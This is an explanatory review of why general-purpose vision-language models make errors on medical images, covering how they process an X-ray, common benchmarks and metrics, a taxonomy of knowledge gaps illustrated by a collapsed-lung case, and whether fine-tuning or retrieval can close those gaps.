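# Medical knowledge gaps in general-purpose vision-language models, and whether fine-tuning or retrieval closes them

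## How a vision-language model answers a medical question

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a chest X-ray and the question "Is there a collapsed lung?", it can reply yes or no, draft a radiology report, or explain the finding to a patient in plain language. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose models, meaning their makers trained them on broad data and did not specially adapt them to medicine. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

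In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical tests for language models, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe clinicians using these models in routine work, both through ChatGPT and through tools inside electronic health records. They also judge that frontier models have largely mastered basic exam questions that ask for recalled medical facts. Models that write radiology reports, however, have persistent faults, including invented findings and omissions, according to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 studies. Whether missing medical knowledge causes such faults, and whether fine-tuning or retrieval would fix them, depends partly on how a model turns an image into text.

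### One X-ray, from pixels to words

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models that anyone can download, has this design. Google DeepMind describes it in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and other researchers have since published enough numbers about it to trace how the model processes a single X-ray.

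The software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels. The vision encoder cuts this square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The method goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which treated the patches of a picture the way language models treat words. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the picture, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector using the others, so by the end the vector for a patch at the edge of the lung also carries information about its surroundings.

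The meaning of those numbers depends on how the encoder was trained. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, was trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them.

The connector then shrinks this output and converts it. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an averaging step reduces the 64-by-64 grid to 16 by 16. That leaves 256 vectors for the whole X-ray, each covering a 56-by-56-pixel square. A single layer of multiplication then brings every vector to the length the language model uses, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter version, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports. Because image vectors and word vectors then have the same length, the software can join them into one sequence, as *PaliGemma* (2024) describes for an earlier Google model with the same kind of connector.

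The connector seems to do little beyond this change of format. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 medical models on breast ultrasound, chest CT and chest X-ray images. The study used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers to test what information those numbers contain. A probe placed after the connector sorted the images about as accurately as one placed before it.

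Detail can be lost earlier, when the image is resized. Google DeepMind notes that resizing every image to one fixed square can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Its optional fix cuts a large image into several crops and encodes each one separately. Lost detail matters in X-rays because a small collapsed lung may show only as a hairline near the chest wall. If the original X-ray is 2,688 pixels wide, the resized copy has one pixel for every three across the original's width.

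The third part, the language model, receives the 256 image vectors together with the question, which software has already split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 262,000 tokens in Gemma 3. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next. For the question "Is there a collapsed lung? Answer yes or no", the whole medical judgement may depend on one step, in which the model gives either "yes" or "no" the higher probability. Writing a report takes several hundred such steps. Some evaluators have the software always pick the most probable token, so that the same prompt gives the same answer. Others have it draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answer can change from one run to the next.

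Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a "thinking mode" for the successors of Gemma 3. The model generates the reasoning token by token, just as it generates the answer, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. If it mistakenly writes "the lung edges look normal" while reasoning, that error becomes part of the input for its conclusion.

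The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is an exception to the three-part design because it has no vision encoder. It passes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one light conversion step, and the language model does the rest of the processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts it and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large downloadable encoder-free models that handle text, sound and images together.

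Dropping the encoder makes a model worse at using images, at least early in training. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a ready-made encoder and asked them about pictures of documents. The real image raised accuracy on the digits in the answers from 62% to 90% in models with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points in models without it. They found that large encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, close most of this gap. None of the images were medical, so we don't know whether the same holds for a very thin line on an X-ray.

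It is unclear how far this description applies to closed frontier models, because outsiders can study little besides their answers. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes, for example, that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or image encoder.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has about 4.3 billion of them, counting the vision encoder. Whatever the model retains about anatomy or disease is spread across these numbers, so an engineer can't correct what it learned about collapsed lungs by editing a single entry. The prompt is everything a user or program gives the model, which can include the image, the question, the patient's history and a page from a guideline. Gemma 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, and an X-ray takes up 256 of them, which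 leaves plenty of room for text.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) presents side by side two text-only tests that differ in where the model gets the information it needs. A MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur and asks for the likely cause. The prompt doesn't explain murmurs, so that knowledge has to come from the model's weights. A PubMedQA question includes the abstract of a research article, and the answer follows from the abstract.

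Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so its weights cannot contain a treatment guideline issued after that month. The model can use such a guideline only if the prompt includes it.

An image question draws on both. It is general knowledge that a thin line with no lung markings beyond it suggests a collapsed lung, and the weights can hold this or a textbook passage in the prompt can supply it. No textbook can tell the model whether this patient's X-ray has such a line. The model has to recognize the line in the image by linking a certain pattern in the 256 vectors to the word "line", and training has to build that skill into the weights. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) used a prompt that separates these steps. It told GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, to describe the picture first, then recall relevant medical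 knowledge that the question did not mention, and then reason its way to an answer. Graders could then see which stage had gone wrong.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, here on medical images and text. The general-purpose model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the fine-tuned model is a medical model.

Retrieval changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. For each question, a search program finds relevant documents or past cases, such as a textbook passage on collapsed lungs or the reports on similar X-rays, and adds them to the prompt.

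An agent is a model that chooses which steps to take before it answers. It might search, search again with different words if the results don't help, and then call a separate program that measures the heart on the X-ray.

MedGemma will be the standard example of a medical model here. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced the model, which is based on Gemma 3. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma has the same three parts as Gemma 3 and processes an X-ray in the same steps, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the medical training better than comparing unrelated models could.

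### Question formats and the tests that recur

Researchers ask these models medical questions in three main formats. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, and random guessing scores 25% with four options or 20% with five. Guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions. A free-text question lists no answers, so the model has to write the diagnosis or description itself. Older systems for medical images could only pick from a fixed set of answers. *Medical visual question answering with multimodal* (Noshin, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, dates the general move to free text to about 2024.

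Even multiple-choice answers can be hard to grade. Warner and colleagues noticed their software marking correct answers as wrong because the model had ignored the requested format. Small models and medical models did this more often, though GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when instructed to give a letter. The researchers rewrote the grader to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both. Without this change, the grader would make medical models look worse than they are.

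Grading free-text answers requires a judgement about meaning. Some researchers grade the answers by hand, some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and many now use a second language model to grade. Counting shared words is easy but crude, since two phrases can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

A handful of tests come up again and again:

- MedQA is text-only. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from real and mock medical licensing exams. The English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, and most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a next step.
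- VQA-RAD uses images. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, had 15 clinical trainees write questions about 315 scans of the head, chest and abdomen, each from a different patient. Of the 3,515 questions some want yes or no and others a short free answer, and the image alone has to be enough to answer them.
- The NEJM Image Challenge is a weekly quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* describes each item as an image, sometimes a short case description, and a question with five options. That study used 945 of them.
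- The JAMA Clinical Challenge, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, presents difficult real cases with four options and asks "What is your diagnosis?" or "What would you do next?"
- HealthBench is text-only and free-text. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria by which a grading model scores each reply.
- MedXpertQA has a text-only part and an image part. The image part, according to *OctoMed* (2025), has 2,000 multiple-choice questions with five options each.

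Studies can use the same test in different ways. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the JAMA cases with their images. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) used 1,524 cases from the same journal without the images, to test text-only models. *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic in which a model plays the doctor, used 120 cases from the NEJM quiz with their images but removed the five answer options, so the model had to answer in free text.

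### Accuracy, recall and specificity

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. For a yes/no question about a scan it can mislead badly.

A model that always answers "no" when asked whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung has an accuracy of 50% on a set of 100 X-rays, 50 of which show one. Its recall, the share of cases with the finding that it reports as having it, is 0 of 50, or 0%. Its specificity, the share of cases without the finding that it reports as not having it, is 50 of 50, or 100%. A model that always answers "yes" has the same accuracy, but its recall is 100% and its specificity is 0%. The first model misses every collapsed lung, while the second would lead to treatment for every patient without one.

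Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The always-no model's balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance level. Balanced accuracy equals accuracy when there are as many sick patients as healthy ones, but the two differ when the finding is rare, as most findings are. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung. The always-no model now has an accuracy of 90%, but its recall is still 0% and its balanced accuracy is still 50%.

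Lau and colleagues guarded against part of this problem in VQA-RAD. Among the trainees' original questions, "yes" is the right answer 405 times and "no" 406 times, and the researchers included always-yes and always-no baselines. But the answers may not be balanced within each kind of finding, so a model can still score well overall while missing most cases of a particular disease.

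## What it means for a model to lack medical knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer about a scan may lack medical knowledge in any of four senses, and fixing one may not fix the others.

- Fact gap: the model's weights don't hold a general medical fact, so it can't state the fact even when someone asks for it in plain text.
- Recognition gap: the model can't link a pattern in the image to the finding it represents. It may describe collapsed lungs perfectly and still miss one.
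- Reasoning gap: the model has the facts and the finding but doesn't combine them into the right answer.
- Information gap: the answer depends on something that training could not have supplied, such as this patient's record or a guideline issued after the training data ended, and the prompt doesn't contain it either.

### One patient, one wrong answer, four causes

Suppose a 41-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a mild ache on the right side of his chest but no shortness of breath. His X-ray shows a collapsed right lung, with 3 centimetres of air between the lung and the chest wall, and his hospital record lists emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs. A doctor gives a model the X-ray, the symptoms and the record, and asks whether he should go home with a follow-up appointment or get a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out.

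The man's emphysema makes "go home" the wrong answer. Doctors call a collapse primary when the patient has no lung disease and secondary when a lung disease underlies it. The 2023 *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease*, by Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, accepts observation alone as an option for adults with a primary collapse and few or no symptoms, however large the collapse. Secondary collapses are more dangerous because the air leak tends to last and the patient has less breathing capacity to spare. For these, doctors rarely recommend observation and prefer a chest tube or surgery, according to the review *Conservative management of spontaneous pneumothorax*, so the man should get the drain.

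Any of the four gaps can produce this error. With a fact gap, the model detects the collapse and processes the record, but it has learned only the rule that patients with mild symptoms can go home, without the exception for lung disease. With a recognition gap, it has learned the exception but classifies the X-ray as normal and attributes the ache to a strained muscle. With a reasoning gap, it can state the exception and report the collapse when the doctor asks about each separately, but when given the whole case, it recommends sending the man home because his symptoms are mild, without applying the exception. An information gap arises if the doctor forgets to attach the record. The model then applies the rule for a primary collapse, which fits the information it was given, even though the man's lung disease means his collapse isn't primary.

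The missing knowledge can also be a guideline, and the error may then be in the opposite direction. Suppose a healthy 22-year-old man has the same X-ray and no symptoms. The older British rules counted a lung collapse as large if the rim of air at the root of the lung was wider than 2 centimetres, as *A need to reconsider guidelines on management of primary spontaneous pneumothorax?* explains. For a large collapse, they suggested a needle or a drain, according to *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England*. A model that follows the old rules would recommend a procedure that the 2023 guideline lets him avoid.

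Whether not knowing a guideline is a fact gap or an information gap depends on whether it was published before the model's training data ended. The 2023 guideline came out before Gemma 4's training data ended, so not knowing it would be a fact gap for that model. CHEST Physician's *Panelists to preview updated CHEST guidelines on pneumothorax persistent air leak* reports that the American chest physicians' organization last issued guidance on collapsed lungs in 2001 and scheduled its replacement for 2026. Not knowing the replacement would be an information gap.

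### Telling the gaps apart

A tester can't tell from the answer "go home" alone what caused it, so the tester has to ask more questions. Each row of this table describes a hypothetical model with only the gap named in that row.

| Gap | What to try | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ask in text, without the image, whether a collapsed lung in a patient with emphysema usually calls for a drain | The model gets this wrong |
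| Recognition | Ask whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung; then supply the finding in words and repeat the original question | The model says the X-ray is normal; with the finding in words, it recommends the drain |
| Reasoning | Try all of the above | The model states the fact and names the finding, but still sends the man home |
| Information | Add the missing record to the prompt | The model recommends the drain |

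Real models often have several gaps at once, so they don't always fit this pattern. A model that can't detect the collapse and hasn't learned the exception will still output "go home" after a tester supplies the finding. If the tester stopped there, they would wrongly conclude that the model could read the X-ray.

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 radiology teaching cases, each with a short history, about eight images on average and five possible diagnoses. GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, got about 46% right from the history and images alone, and about 88% when it was also given an expert's written summary of the images. With the summary, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and the medical model MedGemma-27B gained between 41 and 51 points. But when the models wrote their own descriptions of the images before answering, all four did worse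 than with the history and images alone, by 3 to 12.5 points. The models could usually reach the diagnosis from an accurate description of the images, but they couldn't write that description themselves.

That looks like a very large recognition gap, though some of it may reflect reasoning, because whoever writes a good summary has already picked out the important findings from eight images and put them together. Yao and colleagues also tried shorter expert hints about the individual images, and scores were 8 to 15 points higher with the summary than with these hints. The hints alone must therefore have added at least 26 points, so the selection and ordering of findings in the summary can explain only part of the effect.

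Text in the prompt also strongly influences these models' answers, whether or not it is correct. In the image tests in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), leading vision-language models consistently followed the text when it conflicted with the image. A false finding in the prompt could presumably turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports a strict test of whether models can identify a finding, in which they had to draw a box around the relevant region in 418 items based on radiology images. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true region was at least half the total area the two covered. GPT-5.5 did best of the ready-made models, with 17.9% correct, but none of them clearly beat always drawing a box in the centre. Failing this test doesn't prove that a model can't recognize the finding, because a model might recognize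 a collapsed lung and still be bad at giving coordinates.

A probe can further divide the recognition gap by cause. If a probe detects a collapsed lung in the vision encoder's output but the model reports that it's absent, the language model isn't using information the encoder captured. If the probe detects nothing, better use of the encoder's output won't help. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) attributes failures to both causes. Covering up the finding is a cruder check, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test that hid the main lesion in 200 skin images. In 88% of cases, the model defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, instead of declining to diagnose.

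### A tumour never seen and a fold of skin

Onychomatricoma is a rare, benign tumour of the nail. A model's training data might include several articles about it but no photographs. The model would then list the signs correctly when asked in text, but name a more common disease when shown a photograph. This is a recognition gap rather than a fact gap. If the model can recognize the individual signs in the photograph, such as a thick yellow nail with tiny holes along its free edge, it can still identify the tumour by reasoning from the written description. This fails for diseases whose appearance is hard to describe in words.

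*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,089 published cases. The models received the text and images in stages so that they could revise their diagnoses. GPT-5 did best, but got only 34% completely right. In a case of this nail tumour, one model favoured melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and kept to it even after magnified images, an MRI scan and pathology results all supported a benign tumour. Unfamiliarity with the tumour could explain the first guess, but keeping to it despite the evidence is a reasoning gap, which more photographs of nail tumours might not fix.

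Normal variants raise a different problem. When staff X-ray a patient in bed, a fold of loose skin between the body and the X-ray plate can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. According to *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*, a fold appears as a broad band rather than a thin line, may extend beyond the chest cavity, and leaves blood vessels visible on its far side. Doctors make this mistake too, and Niazi, Minko and colleagues (2018), in *A Case of Pseudo-pneumothorax with Complications*, report on a patient who received a chest tube for a collapse that did not exist, coughed up blood and went into cardiac arrest.

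If a model mistakes a skin fold on a chest X-ray for a collapsed lung, the cause could be any of the three gaps. The model may be unable to describe in text how folds differ from lung edges, it may describe the difference but miss the blood vessels beyond the fold, or it may report the vessels and still diagnose a collapse. The definitions can distinguish these cases only if the tester asks about such small signs. Telling the model "the X-ray shows a skin fold" gives away the answer, while "there is a line near the chest wall" omits the details it needs. Whether an error counts as a failure of perception or of reasoning therefore depends on how much detail the tester chooses to include when describing the image.

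One of Yang and colleagues' cases could be graded as an error of either perception or reasoning. The patient had a harmless condition in which a loop of bowel lies between the liver and the diaphragm. A model mistook gas in the bowel for gas in the gallbladder and diagnosed a severe infection. Yang and colleagues count this as an error of perception, but another grader could reasonably decide that the model detected the gas correctly and reasoned wrongly about where it came from.

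### Why studies disagree about the main bottleneck

Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, found that models failed more often because of faulty reasoning than because they lacked medical knowledge. Their test, Neural-MedBench, has 200 tasks built from 120 neurology cases with brain scans, histories and clinical notes. They ran 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma, and two neurologists sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by main cause. The neurologists attributed 51% to reasoning, meaning that the model had described the features correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. They attributed 27% to failures of perception, 13% to findings that the model had invented, and 9% to missing medical knowledge.

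Reasoning failures may not be more common than failures to read the image. An invented finding is also a failure to read the image, and adding invented findings to the perceptual failures gives 40%, compared with 51% for reasoning failures. With only 100 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, attribute errors on medical image questions to faulty perception. They tested seven models on five sets of these questions, asking for either a short direct answer or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy fell from 72% to 67%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 50% to 46%. The researchers argue that a model reasoning step by step first describes the image in words and then relies more on that description than on the image, so an early misreading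 affects the later steps.

To test this, they helped four of the models see the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, by supplying a box marking the relevant region and a description written by a stronger model. Step-by-step accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, rose from 66% to 84%. Its accuracy when answering directly rose from 72% to 84%, so reasoning step by step no longer made it less accurate. Wrong boxes and descriptions severely lowered step-by-step accuracy.

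Perception can't be the full explanation, however. Hulu-Med, a medical model, scored 87% on SLAKE with direct answers and 63% with reasoning. Given the box and the description, it still reached only 78% with reasoning, against 88% without. Wu and colleagues suggest that its direct answers may rely on language patterns from medical training. Answer format might also matter, since one prompt asked for a single word or phrase and the other for a full chain of reasoning.

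Reasoning sometimes helps. Yao and colleagues found that it usually added 5 to 7 points on their multi-image cases. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* found that asking a model to describe a skin lesion before diagnosing it raised accuracy. Yang and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from reasoning in the Qwen3-VL family.

*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) scored models' explanations on 1,500 questions about figures from biomedical articles. Each question has a checklist of claims that a good explanation should contain. Some describe what the image shows, some state general medical facts, and some connect the evidence to the answer. GPT-5-mini graded whether each explanation mentioned these claims and got them right. The researchers then replaced every image with a blank one and repeated the test on five models, including Gemini 3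 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores for medical facts fell by 19% to 26%, less than scores for claims about the image (41% to 76%) and for the connecting steps (32% to 64%).

One would expect factual scores to hold up best without the images, because a general fact about emphysema is the same whether or not anyone can see the X-ray. This result therefore doesn't show that missing facts rarely cause errors. The scores with the images are more informative. GPT-5-mini scored 62 for perception, 71 for medical facts and 80 for the connecting steps, and perception was also the weakest of the three for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of GPT-5-mini's perception loss came from omission. It mentioned 68% of the visual findings on the checklists and described 91% of those correctly, so its low score may partly reflect findings that it detected but left out.

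Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of cases. Jing and colleagues used baseline models to filter out easy cases, and only a quarter of their tasks involve identifying a lesion, while 46% require the model to explain its reasoning. Yao and colleagues removed 1,254 cases that text-only models could solve using the history alone, so the remaining cases depend on the images. Many of the questions Wu and colleagues used are short and about a single image, so reasoning has little to add and can easily introduce errors. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RadSight*, also identify low-level perception as the bottleneck, because medical models failed at basics such as a lesion's location, size and density. But all six kinds of task in their 1.13-million-sample benchmark involve interpreting radiology images.

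How graders label errors matters just as much. Suppose the model writes that the man's lungs look normal, that he has therefore strained a muscle, and that he can go home. All three statements are wrong, and the second and third follow from the first. A grader who looks for the original error counts one failure of recognition, while one who labels each statement separately might add two failures of reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) takes the first approach for physics and geometry diagrams, counting a misidentified element, the faulty explanation built on it and the resulting wrong number all as perception errors. In medicine, the graders for *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, usually traced a wrong treatment plan to a misreading or omission two steps earlier.

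Graders also have to infer what a model detected in an image from its written answer. A model can mention brain shrinkage because the patient's history suggests dementia, without having detected it on the scan. Under Jing and colleagues' definitions, a grader could count this as a correct observation and attribute any later error to reasoning.

Even within one benchmark, the share of errors attributed to missing medical knowledge depends on how the errors are labelled. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps for Yao and colleagues and found errors in 44. They attributed 34 to image reading, 10 to reasoning and none to missing medical knowledge. GPT-5, which graded a larger sample and could give a step several labels, found 1,509 faulty steps and attributed 64% to image reading, 39% to reasoning and 24% to medical knowledge.

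Experiments that change the input are better evidence than labels because they don't depend on a grader's guess about causes. They suggest that recognition is the larger obstacle in radiology, at least for the 2025 models that Yao and colleagues tested. Reasoning may well matter more in neurology cases where the scan is just one of many clues. None of these studies found that missing facts were the main problem.

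### What fine-tuning and retrieval would have to do

The case for fine-tuning rests on three premises:

1. The missing item is in data that developers can get.
2. Training stores it in the weights in a form that the model can use.
3. What the model has learned carries over to new patients and new wordings.

There should be enough data for the case of the man with emphysema, since textbooks contain the exception for lung disease and hospitals have many X-rays of collapsed lungs. There may be too few photographs of the nail tumour. Ensuring that a model can use what it has learned is harder, because it could learn to answer a multiple-choice exam question about emphysema correctly and still not apply the exception when reading an X-ray.

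Gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to data from other sources. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and its scores rose 13 points on tests from the same sources as the training data but only 3.5 points on two tests from other sources. No amount of fine-tuning beforehand can close an information gap.

Retrieval depends on different premises:

1. Someone has written the item down, or stored it as a past case, where a program can search for it.
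2. The search finds it.
3. The model uses it correctly.

Guidelines and patient records meet the first condition, so retrieval is the natural remedy for information gaps and a plausible one for fact gaps. Retrieval is harder to apply to recognition because no textbook describes this man's X-ray, though a database can supply similar images.

The search may also depend on the skill the model lacks. If the model misreads an X-ray of a collapsed lung as normal, it will search for "mild chest ache" and never reach the page on collapsed lungs. Searching by image avoids this only if the search program's encoder detects the collapse. Even a good query can return the 2010 guideline instead of the 2023 one.

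Finally, the model has to apply what it retrieves. The right page might contain both the rule for healthy patients and the exception for those with lung disease, and the model could still apply the wrong one. This is most likely with a reasoning gap, where the model already had the exception in its weights but failed to use it.

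## Why general training leaves gaps, and where in the model they appear

Fine-tuning and retrieval can only supply medical material that someone has in usable form, and usable images are often lacking. Developers of frontier models don't publish lists of the medical images they train on, so outsiders can't directly check what is missing. But they can study the public collections that a general-purpose model could have learned from and inspect the internals of models that anyone can download.

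### Private archives and published figures

Hospitals have the scans and reports a model would need, but privacy rules, licences and the cost of expert labelling keep many of them out of public datasets. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical image datasets released between 2000 and 2025. Most public medical datasets contain thousands of images, while general collections such as LAION-5B contain billions. The larger medical collections tend to be proprietary or gathered from public sources such as Twitter and PubMed, according to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025).

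A text-only study, *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), gives a small example of how this affects a model. Doctors write "AVSS" in hospital notes for "afebrile, vital signs stable". The abbreviation never appeared with its meaning in C4 or RedPajama, two large collections of training text. Every model in the study except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the question about it wrong.

The evidence for images is less direct. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans that outperformed frontier models at locating, describing and diagnosing abnormalities. The paper names the lack of private clinical data as a major limitation of general-purpose models. But Neuro-VL also has a vision encoder designed around the structure of brain scans, so we can't attribute its lead to the data alone.

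The main public substitute for hospital archives is PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. For *BIOMEDICA*, Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted 24 million captioned figures from 6 million of the archive's articles. About 12.4 million are plots and charts. Only 1.9 million, or 8%, are clinical images such as X-rays and CT scans, and another 2.5 million are microscope images. The median figure is 709 by 476 pixels, far smaller than an original X-ray.

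Many of these figures also combine several pictures. *MedPMC* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of BIOMEDICA's figures have multiple panels. The multi-panel figures split for MedPMC's own collection yielded an average of 9.2 panels each. If a model resizes a three-by-three figure to 896 by 896 pixels, each panel is about 300 by 300 pixels. The figure's single caption also has to cover all nine panels.

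Kim and colleagues then tested whether this matters. They retrained Lozano and colleagues' BIOMEDICA encoder from the same starting weights, changing only the data. The new data were 11 million image-caption pairs from the same archive, with most charts removed and many multi-panel figures split into panels, each matched to its part of the caption. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with a finding higher than one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over 26 image tests in 11 specialties, AUC rose by 0.071, although the new collection had fewer than half as many pairs as BIOMEDICA.

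Because only the data changed, this is good evidence that the make-up of the training data affects recognition, though it doesn't show which part of the cleaning helped. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the general-purpose encoder in LLaVA-Med, an early medical model, with their own. Accuracy on questions about diagnosis and lesion grading rose from 34% to 45%. On a test that required more reasoning about patients, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

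Researchers also choose which pictures to publish and often mark the finding on them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists arrows, circles and measurement calipers among the hints that can give away the answer to a medical image question. *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (2024) proposed that models whose training data includes scientific literature may learn to use such markers. If so, a model could learn to look for the arrow rather than the disease and then miss the disease in an unmarked scan, but this last step is conjecture.

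The selection of pictures may be less harmful than it sounds, at least for skin. Kim and colleagues compared 10,524 photographs of hospital patients at Yale with published skin photographs and three widely used public skin datasets. The most similar picture came from the published photographs for 51.5% of the patient photographs, and from the next best source for 21.2%.

### Normal anatomy and rare diseases

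People who write captions leave out what seems obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) documents this for general images and finds that models trained on such captions do poorly on reasoning that depends on the missing information. Radiologists similarly leave some normal findings out of their reports. *SemEnrich* (2026) used software to add normal findings that seemed to be missing from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital chest X-rays. It added sentences to 58.8% of the training reports. The most common addition was a normal heart size, in 22% of reports. When a report doesn't mention the heart, a model training on it has no words to link to the appearance of a normal heart.

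Models seem to be bad at checking anatomy in an image. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested leading models of the time on the relative positions of structures in scans, and their accuracy was around 50%, which is chance. But more than 75% of GPT-4o's answers matched where the structures usually are. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on unusual anatomy. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of errors were answers that would be right for a typical body. Giving GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro more computation for reasoning didn't raise their accuracy.

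So these models have learned the textbook facts about normal anatomy and give them as answers whether or not the image agrees. Incomplete captions could be the cause, but one result suggests otherwise. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on CT scans. Removing all the normal findings from its training reports raised its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported findings that are correct, from 0.304 to 0.427. Its developers argue that a language model can produce "the heart is normal" from habit, so training on such sentences teaches it to ignore the image. Adding normal findings to captions might therefore help an encoder but harm the language model that receives its output.

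Accuracy on rare diseases correlates with the number of training examples, though the clearest evidence is text-only. *Diagnosing our datasets* estimated how often clinical abbreviations appeared with their meanings in training text. The correlation between this count and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models. Larger versions of LLaMA, a family of language models, did better on the rarer terms.

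Image results show a similar decline. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray software, performance fell steadily from diseases present in more than 10% of cases to those present in fewer than 0.1%, and the gap remained large for every team. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1, on chest X-rays. The models missed 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs, while the findings they most often falsely reported were common ones, such as fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. *HalluCXR* attributes this to how often findings appear in the training data, but that is an inference, and fractures and collapsed lungs can also be harder to spot than an enlarged heart.

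A model can sometimes learn to recognize a condition well from few examples, so how it learns may matter as much as how many examples it sees. *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography* (2026) reports that a specialized model detected collapsed lungs on chest CT with an AUC of 0.942 after training with only 127 positive scans. The model has a separate internal query for each disease, which is meant to keep common diseases from drowning out rare ones.

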